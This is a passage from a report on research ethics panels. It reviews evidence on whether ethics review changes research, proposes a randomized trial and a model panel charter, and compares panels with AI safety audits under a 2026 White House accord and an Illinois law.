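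The method probably works best for changes that researchers are happy to make. Schuurbiers notes that visitors depend on their hosts' goodwill and so have to limit their criticism. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein write in *From Affect to Action* that laboratories tend to treat such visitors either as hostile outsiders or as insiders who have been won over. Visitors may therefore not hear about important decisions if they are treated as outsiders, or may stop questioning them if they become insiders.

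### A COVID-19 project in 2026

Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, used the same method in a large German research project. They recruited five early-career researchers, one of whom dropped out for lack of time. The other four did 12 weekly exercises and answered the same interview questions before and after. The study had no comparison group.

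Most of the changes were in what the researchers said. One began to count the general public among the people with a stake in the work, and another spoke with more sympathy about people's fear and anger during the pandemic. Some changes were practical. One researcher looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and another redistributed project money within the research group.

A fourth researcher at first thought that talking to the public took time away from the laboratory, but by the end planned to present results at an open day. The study describes this as a gradual change over 12 weeks of reflection. But the researcher had also received "very nice reflections from the public", which alone might have changed the researcher's mind. A comparison group that did similar outreach without the exercises could have helped separate the two causes.

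### Ethics flags at an AI conference

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, some of which now review its ethics. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. *Atomist or holist* lists problems with such statements, including a lack of guidance for authors and pressure from their institutions. Authors can also write the statement after finishing the research, without changing anything else in the paper.

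In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to research that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns at another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers there can flag a concern by ticking a box. ICLR publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects, so the researchers could follow flagged papers after the conference's review.

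The researchers collected nearly 48,000 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 with flags, 1,857 of which had been withdrawn or rejected. They found later public versions of 446 of these, read both versions of each, and classified how the parts relevant to the reviewer's concern differed.

| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
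| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The real changes in the 76 papers included removing identifying details, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. Most of these changed how the research was conducted.

The 17% could be too low as a measure of the flags' influence. It leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted. Some flagged authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted, so they had nothing to change. The 17% could also be too high, because researchers often improve a rejected paper before submitting it elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues had no matching group of unflagged papers to show how often authors add a safety test or remove identifying details when no reviewer has flagged the paper.

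The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of later versions. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed. One said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged.

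Nishi and colleagues conclude that reviewers lose their influence once they reject a paper. They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review ethics before the research is done. Reviewing earlier would bring conferences closer to Stanford's approach. Stanford's panel has the advantage of reviewing projects before most of the work begins and holding up funding the researchers want.

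### What researchers' own accounts can show

| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 41 proposals; survey answers from 23 projects | None | 58% reported some influence on design | Relies on self-reports |
| Schuurbiers | Eight doctoral students | Four students, interviewed only | Several laboratory members began to wear lab coats | No reported comparison of the two groups' results |
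| Fisher and Guston | 20 laboratories | Paired laboratories, both with visitors | Examples of changed tests and waste disposal | The project's leaders chose the examples |
| Yaddanapudi and colleagues | Four researchers | None | Mostly changes in awareness and attitude | Very small sample |
| Nishi and colleagues | 446 resubmitted papers | None | 17% changed methods or procedures | Omits accepted and abandoned papers |

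Only the conference study is based mainly on comparing documents, while the others rely heavily on what researchers said about themselves or told a visitor.

Only the researchers can say whether a panel's question was new to them, whether the paperwork was a burden, or whether they dropped an idea before writing it down, so their accounts are the best evidence on these points. They can also tell an evaluator where to look. For example, if an engineer says that her team added a privacy safeguard after the panel's comments, anyone with both versions of the plan can check.

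Researchers' own reports are much weaker evidence that the review caused a change, because the researchers have to guess what they would have done without it. They may also want to please whoever is asking. Stanford's researchers might apply to the same program again, and those in the German study had spent 12 weeks talking to their interviewer. *Machine learning for precision medicine* adds that people rarely put their ethical beliefs into words, so direct questions can produce superficial answers. It instead gave AI developers a group design task and observed whether they raised ethical issues themselves.

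At Stanford, 58% of researchers surveyed said the ethics review had influenced their design, but only a quarter of those interviewed could name a change. Some of this gap is due to projects that had barely started. The survey question was also vague, so a researcher who had thought about privacy but changed nothing could still say the review had "influenced" the design.

### A trial with random assignment

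A better study would begin with proposals that a funder has already approved on scientific merit. The funder would randomly assign half of them to an ethics review. The other applicants would have the same time to revise their plans without one, and would be reviewed later, before receiving any money. No risky project would go unreviewed, and until the second group's review began, the two groups would differ only by chance and in whether they had been reviewed.

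1. Every team submits a detailed plan before it learns which group it is in.
2. The funder assigns proposals at random, keeping those from the same laboratory together because colleagues talk to each other.
3. The first group gets the ethics review. Both groups get ordinary technical comments and the same deadline.
4. Every team submits a revised plan. Someone outside the study removes the ethics statements and any mention of the panel.
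5. Two assessors compare the versions without knowing which group a team was in or which version came first. They record changes of wording, conduct and direction separately, and say which version they think is ethically better.
6. After two years, the assessors check whether the teams did what their plans promised.

The fifth step matters most because assessors who knew that a team had been through ethics review might look harder for improvements, and those who knew which version was newer might assume it was better. Asking assessors which version they prefer also helps distinguish a useful change from one that only satisfied the panel.

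A similar comparison of documents has worked in medicine. *Overcoming barriers to implementation of patient engagement in clinical trials* compared a proposed study plan with the approved one section by section and used logs of the teams' meetings to explain the differences.

Suppose the trial has 100 proposals in each group, and 25 of the reviewed plans change in conduct or direction, compared with 10 of the others. The review's effect is then 15 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the panel might have taken credit for all 25 changes, although about 10 would probably have happened anyway. The trial would still count teams that withdraw, so its result would include projects that researchers abandoned because of the review.

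A trial of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Stanford took about five years to review 160 proposals, so several funders would probably have to run the trial together. Changes of direction are likely to be rarer, and detecting an increase from 2% to 8% would require about 410 proposals. Adding a third group that wrote an ethics statement but got no panel comments could show how much of the effect comes from writing the statement, but would make the trial 50% larger.

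Participants may not follow the study design. DARPA lost its comparison group when contractors who were supposed to work without its ethics advisers asked them for advice. Promising everyone a review before the end would reduce this problem, although some teams might still consult an ethicist of their own.

The trial would also miss any changes teams made because they expected a review, since every team would know about the review before submitting its first plan. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* suggests comparing the projects a funder supports before and after it introduces an ethics statement. This could detect a change in what researchers propose, but AI research changes quickly, so the projects might have been different anyway. A funder that runs many grant competitions could instead randomly choose which ones to announce with an ethics review, then compare the first drafts submitted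 to the two groups.

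## How to set up a panel that can change a decision

Nobody has yet run a randomized trial of that kind, so anyone founding a panel has to rely on a few case histories and some published advice. In the fullest guide for companies, *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list options for a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, voting and resources, but recommend no single design because they think most of the choices depend on the company. Christensen, Grossman and colleagues (2025) set up a small panel for an aid program in Niger, and their *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* proposes specific rules that others could copy.

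Neither work compares panels that had a feature with panels that lacked it. The best-documented cases allow a rough comparison.

| Panel | When it advised | Power to hold up work | Advice public? | Clearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA committee, with its vote | Before patients enrolled | Yes | Yes | Better safety data for the first approved study |
| The same committee, without its vote | Before patients enrolled | Only until it finished its review | Yes | Advice that local boards and the FDA could use |
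| Genome project's ELSI working group | Alongside the research | No | Yes | Helped change how employment law treats genetic tests |
| Ethics Advisory Board on IVF | Before funding | Yes | Yes | Found the research acceptable, then closed; no funding for 13 years |
| 1988 fetal tissue panel | After officials suspended funding | No | Yes | No change at first; similar safeguards in a 1993 law |
| 2020 fetal tissue board | Before funding | Yes, through the health secretary | Votes and reasons | Opposed 13 of 14 projects, as the administration probably wanted |
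| A DARPA ethics working group | While contractors were designing | No | No | Contractors changed designs, by a member's account |
| Axon's ethics board | Before some launches | No | Yes, within limits | One product changed, one postponed; drones paused after resignations |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Alongside the work | No | Yes | No clear change of direction |
| OpenAI's well-being council | After the announcement | No | Only through the press | Product shelved, with several other likely causes |

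These cases are better evidence of how sponsors defeat panels than of what makes a panel succeed. The table has only nine panels, many of them well known because of a quarrel, so it probably leaves out panels that quietly improved a program or quietly did nothing. The panels also combined several features. The recombinant DNA committee had a vote, public meetings and applicants who needed NIH's money, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is that committee before and after it lost its vote, but gene therapy had matured in the meantime.

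### Which decisions the panel may take up

A sponsor can limit the panel to safeguards, let it question particular aims, or let it recommend stopping the whole program. A panel limited to safeguards is easy to accept and quick to work with, but nobody asks whether the work should go on. For *Public trust and 'ethics review' as a commodity*, Samuel and Farsides (2017) interviewed 20 people connected with Genomics England, the company behind a project to sequence 100,000 genomes from British patients. The company's ethics committee had serious debates about consent, data security and commercial access, but saw no need to question whether genomics was worth bringing into the health service. The Human Genome Project's ethics program also didn't ask whether the work should go on.

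A panel that may recommend stopping the program can question whether it should continue, but the panel will sometimes be judging budgets and priorities it knows little about. The sponsor will also be tempted to choose less critical members. A sensible compromise is to let the panel oppose any aim or line of work, and to ask someone the program does not pay whether the whole program is worth its cost.

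Members should negotiate the panel's remit before they join. *Reflections on different governance styles in regulating science* quotes an interviewee who complained that policymakers take up only advice that fits a "pre-made set of possibilities", and who thought negotiating that set was what mattered. The panel also needs the right to add topics, which NIH's biosecurity board lacked. There is good evidence that a narrow remit keeps questions out, but little evidence that a wide one changes programs, because the DARPA adviser who could question whole programs did so in secret.

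### When the panel sees the plans

Changing a plan costs little before the sponsor signs contracts, but the plan may be too vague to judge. Before a launch, the panel can examine a real product, but the sponsor has already spent the money and may have promised the product to customers. The worst time to consult a panel is after an announcement, as OpenAI's council found.

Reviewing the plans twice gives most of both advantages but requires more meetings. Christensen and colleagues go further, recommending a schedule of reviews and a list of events that trigger an emergency meeting. Their program in Niger helped young men migrate legally for work. Five paid advisers were to meet every three months during its main year. They advised on expanding from 110 participants to 940, and then on how to adapt after a military coup, which a panel that only approved the program at the start would have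 missed. The people who ran the program also wrote the account, so it is better evidence that the schedule is practical than that the advice changed much.

The case for early review is fairly strong for this subject. It rests on several panels that came too late and on the conference study, in which few researchers changed their methods after their papers were flagged.

### A gate or only advice

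The strongest power a panel can have is a veto, and the weakest is to give advice that the sponsor may ignore. A middle option is a gate, which delays work until the panel has reported and the sponsor has responded.

Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to reduce risk more than boards without them, but they expect most companies to refuse to create one. The only such company board they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram but does not decide which products Meta builds. Even with a binding contract, a board cannot physically stop a launch, and the worst legal consequence for the company is having to pay for breaking the contract.

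The record only partly supports their view of binding power. The recombinant DNA committee got data that researchers had been reluctant to produce, but officials blocked IVF research by leaving an approval board empty. A veto gives people more reason to try to control who sits on the panel, so a founder who grants one also has to protect the appointments.

A panel that only advises is easy to set up and stays on friendly terms with its sponsor. It can work when the sponsor is undecided, but it tends to fail when the sponsor is in a hurry. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four AI organizations with visible ethics structures and finds that these structures often lacked the authority to change major decisions under pressure. Four organizations are a small sample, but the case of Axon's drones fits the pattern.

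For most sponsors the delaying gate is the best choice. It leaves the final decision with people who are accountable for it, and the power to delay gives the panel leverage. One drawback is the lost time. Another, which Schuett and colleagues point out, is that other teams may check risks less carefully if they assume the board will catch them. The evidence for gates is moderate and comes mainly from one panel, the recombinant DNA committee.

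### Who appoints members, and who pays them

A sponsor that appoints every member can act quickly and find people who understand the technology, but it can also fill the panel with friends. Outside bodies such as universities and patient groups can nominate members instead, which is slower but harder to manipulate. A third option is to let the panel choose its own successors. Schuett and colleagues favor this for independence and suggest that a separate committee pick the first members. However, members may keep appointing people like themselves.

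One proposal would allow board members to be removed only by a special majority and only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, never over the substance of a decision. By contrast, the center's director could dismiss most of the genome project's advisers at will. US agencies can adopt only part of this advice because the agency head usually makes the final appointment, but the head could promise to choose from a list drawn up outside the agency.

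There is strong evidence that a sponsor can defeat a panel by controlling who sits on it. The idea that independent appointment makes a panel more effective is still a guess, because none of the panels in the table chose its own replacement members.

Funding raises a similar problem. A yearly payment from the sponsor is simple, but the sponsor can threaten to cut it. Setting aside a share of the program's budget is safer, though the amount shrinks if the program does. Meta paid several years of funding in advance into a trust for its Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year. Christensen and colleagues say that members' pay must not depend on whether the program ends.

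Most panels also need at least one employee who can read a protocol or test a product between meetings. DeepMind's unpaid reviewers were eminent but seemed unsure how the company used patients' data. This is weak evidence that staff help, because no two panels in the table differed only in funding.

### What the panel may see and say

The sponsor can brief the panel, let it request documents, or let the panel's staff attend design meetings. Briefings protect secrets and save time. But Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may leave out awkward facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, so a board should compare several sources. Attending meetings gives the fullest picture, but over time observers can become friends with the people they observe, a problem that social scientists in laboratories know well.

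Publication, however, can make managers less frank. Christensen and colleagues suggest that members deliberate in private, give the sponsor a written summary and remain free to discuss their recommendations in public. A sponsor could black out trade secrets and personal data.

The evidence on whether publication helps is mixed. Publicity probably helped at Axon and OpenAI, but DeepMind's reviewers published freely without any clear effect on the program's direction. A public report seems to have an effect only if someone who reads it can put pressure on the sponsor.

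### Replies, refusals and endings

A sponsor may have no duty to reply to the panel's advice, a duty to reply at some point, or a duty to reply before it acts. Christensen and colleagues ask researchers to list and explain every departure from the advice when they publish their results. This takes little effort, but the explanations may arrive years after the decision. A reply before the sponsor acts is more useful because the panel can still correct a mistake. Some US officials fear that having to answer everything would make agencies less receptive to advice, so it makes sense to require replies only at the gates and for urgent warnings.

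None of the sponsors in the table had a general duty of this kind, so there is no direct evidence that it works. Its most certain benefit is that a later evaluator would have dated records of the advice and the reasons.

A panel's refusal can be final, go to somebody who may overrule it, or lead to a revised plan. Panels need to be able to ask for revisions. The 2020 fetal tissue board could not, so a missing sentence in a consent form could count toward a refusal. *Trial protocol for the Building Resilience through Socio-Emotional Training (ReSET) programme* describes a simple version of this option for a study of adolescents. An independent committee meets every quarter and may recommend a halt. The researchers must then review all their materials and the protocol, which is a weakness because they are reviewing their own work.

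Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could overrule its ethics board if their own vote reaches the same majority as the ethics board's. Under this rule, after Axon's advisers voted 8 to 4 against the drone pilot, its directors would have needed a two-thirds vote to proceed. The result might have been the same, but the chief executive could not have decided alone.

Christensen and colleagues explain why automatic stopping rules cannot fully replace such judgments. Rules don't cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and they usually specify when to stop but not how to adapt. People can still argue about whether an accident counts. Researchers also often lack up-to-date accident figures for the comparison group, so they cannot tell whether the program has made accidents more common.

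Finally, the founder has to decide how the panel ends. A permanent panel may outlive its purpose, and one that the sponsor can close at any time has a reason to soften its criticism. A fixed end date, with notice and a final public report required if the sponsor closes the panel early, largely avoids both problems. Google's nine-day council shows why these terms should be in writing, although no panel in the table has tested them.

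### A model charter for a $200 million program

Suppose a public research foundation plans to spend $200 million over five years on a home sensor that predicts strokes in older people. It sets aside 3% of that, $6 million in total or $1.2 million a year.

| Use of the set-aside | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A chair for 50 days and six members for 25 days each, at $1,000 a day | $200,000 |
| Three staff: a secretary, an engineer and an investigator | $480,000 |
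| Outside technical tests and legal advice | $150,000 |
| Meetings, travel and consulting older people and their families | $120,000 |
| Grants for independent research on the program's effects | $250,000 |
| Total | $1,200,000 |

Seven members is fewer than usual, since Schuett and colleagues find that most boards have between 10 and 20. They suggest matching the number to the workload, and this panel has only two big reviews. The charter's main clauses could read as follows:

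1. The panel may advise on any aim or line of work in the program, including whether to stop it, and may choose topics itself.
2. Gate 1 comes before the foundation signs development contracts. Gate 2 comes before the first trial in people's homes. Any new use of the sensor must pass a gate of its own.
3. At each gate, the panel has 30 days from receiving complete plans to report, and the foundation has 15 days to publish a reply with reasons. If the panel is late, work may start. If the foundation is late, work waits.
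4. The foundation gives the panel ten days' notice before it announces a new use. The panel may issue an urgent warning at any time, and the foundation must answer within five days.
5. The panel may approve a plan, approve it with conditions, return it for revision or refuse it. Five members must take part, and a majority of those voting decides.
6. Only the foundation's nine trustees may overrule a refusal. They need at least the same share of votes as the refusal had, and must publish their reasons 15 days before work starts.
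7. The foundation chooses members from a list drawn up by a medical academy, an engineering society and an organization for older people. The other members may remove someone only for misconduct or repeated absence, by five votes.
8. Members stay until their successors arrive. If the foundation leaves a seat empty for 60 days, the three nominating bodies fill it. If fewer than five members are available, a university ethics center named in advance does the review.
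9. The foundation pays for two years at a time, in advance. The panel's staff may attend design meetings and must receive any document they request within five days.
10. The panel publishes each report together with the foundation's reply, or on day 45 if there is no reply. It may black out only trade secrets, security details and personal data.
11. The panel ends six months after the program. Closing it earlier or amending this charter takes seven trustees and 90 days' public notice.

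The third clause matters because, as Schuett and colleagues warn, rules requiring too many votes can bias a board toward inaction. Inaction by an advisory board lets the sponsor proceed, but inaction by a board whose approval is required could block everything. The charter therefore has to state what happens if the board or the sponsor doesn't respond.

The delay is affordable. The program spends $40 million a year, or about $110,000 a day, so stopping all work for both 45-day reviews would delay nearly $10 million of spending. If only a fifth of the work has to wait, the delayed spending is about $2 million, or 1% of the budget.

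#### A rushed announcement

In the second year, a report of neglect in care homes causes a scandal. On Tuesday, the foundation's director tells the panel of a plan to announce on Thursday that the sensor will monitor residents for signs of abuse. No charter can stop the director from speaking, but because this is a new use, the foundation cannot spend money on it before a review. The panel can also publish a warning that it had two days' notice instead of ten. Axon's advisers could protest in similar circumstances, but they had no agreed notice period to cite and no power to block spending.

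This would also slow the foundation in a real emergency. A founder who expects emergencies could allow a small trial to start after the five-day reply.

#### A director's veto

At Gate 2 the panel finds that insurers could buy data from the home trial, and refuses the plan by 5 votes to 2. The director rejects the advice, but the rejection has no effect until the trustees vote. Because 71% of the panel voted to refuse, at least seven of the nine trustees (78%) must vote to uphold the rejection, as six (67%) would be too few.

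If only six trustees support the director, the team has to revise the plan. If it then drops the sale of data and the panel approves the trial, the dated objection and the two versions of the plan show that the team changed its conduct. If seven support the director, the trial goes ahead despite the panel's objection, but the public knows who decided and why.

#### A lapsed appointment

If three members' terms run out in the third year, shortly before a review, and the director appoints no replacements, an ordinary charter would leave the panel with four members, too few to vote. Under this charter, the three stay on, and after 60 days the nominating bodies choose their successors. If several members also fall ill, the university center takes over. The director therefore can't block the trial by leaving seats empty, or get it through without a review.

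This arrangement depends on outsiders agreeing in advance to do the work. It also depends on the trustees, because seven of them could rewrite the charter after 90 days. Putting its main clauses into the contracts with the program's other funders would help, because those funders could then object or withhold money.

### Early signs of failure

A founder should not wait five years to find out whether the panel works. Some warning signs appear within months:

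- Members learn about an important decision from the press.
- The agenda is all about wording and consent forms, and nobody has discussed an aim.
- The sponsor opens a policy office that handles the questions the panel used to get, as the genome center did in 1995.
- A seat has been empty for more than 60 days, or the sponsor has canceled two meetings in a row.
- Replies thank the panel without saying what will change.
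- The sponsor mentions the panel often in publicity but seldom in its own planning papers.
- The panel has approved ten plans in a row without conditions.

The last sign is ambiguous, since researchers may be sending better plans because they expect a review. Publicity alone is not a bad sign either. People at Genomics England told Samuel and Farsides that the ethics committee's visibility was vital for patients' confidence. In private, the committee was also struggling with how to explain a consent form that took more than an hour to go through. But one interviewee thought organizations cared more about telling people "who sits on what committee" than about what they were going to do, and by when.

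Members who see several of these signs should write to the trustees first and then publish. Resigning is best kept for last.

### When an outside audit or a regulator fits better

A panel suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and the sponsor is undecided. It is a poor way to check whether a company obeys a known standard. It is also the wrong tool when the sponsor would profit from harming people who have no power over it, or when careful companies lose business to careless ones. A regulator can bind all competitors at once and punish a company that ignores it. But laws take time to pass and can be badly out of date in a fast-moving field.

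An outside audit comes between the two. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, relies heavily on it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

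On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The pledges are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

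The Accord also does not say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as the head of an assessment firm objects in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then praise them. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is right. A sponsor that chooses its own ethics panel creates much the same problem.

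An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the law and assesses the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, sets out the terms in detail.

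| | Panel under the model charter | Auditor under the Accord | Auditor under the Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Should this work go ahead, and how? | Do the company's controls work? | Did the company comply, and are its controls adequate? |
| Independence | Outside nominations and protected seats | "Independent", without a definition | No financial interest on either side; pay cannot depend on the result |
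| Access | Any document, and design meetings | Not defined | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions |
| Publication | Report and reply together | Report to a board committee | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Enforcement | Delay, and a vote of the trustees | None in law | The attorney general can seek penalties |

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and later ones as much as $3 million. These sums are small for companies of this size, so the published report may worry them more.

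The founder of an ethics panel could copy several of these terms, above all the ban on financial interests and the deadline for publication. But an audit cannot replace a panel. The Illinois law deals with catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an audit under it would not have covered whether ChatGPT should offer erotica. Much of the audit also checks whether a company followed its own safety rules, so a developer with lax rules could do well. The audit clauses give the auditor no power to delay a release either.

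An embedded panel and an outside auditor can work together. Once a year, the auditor could check whether the panel received the plans on time, whether every seat was filled, and whether the sponsor answered the panel before acting. These are all questions of fact, and checking them would cost much less than running the panel.
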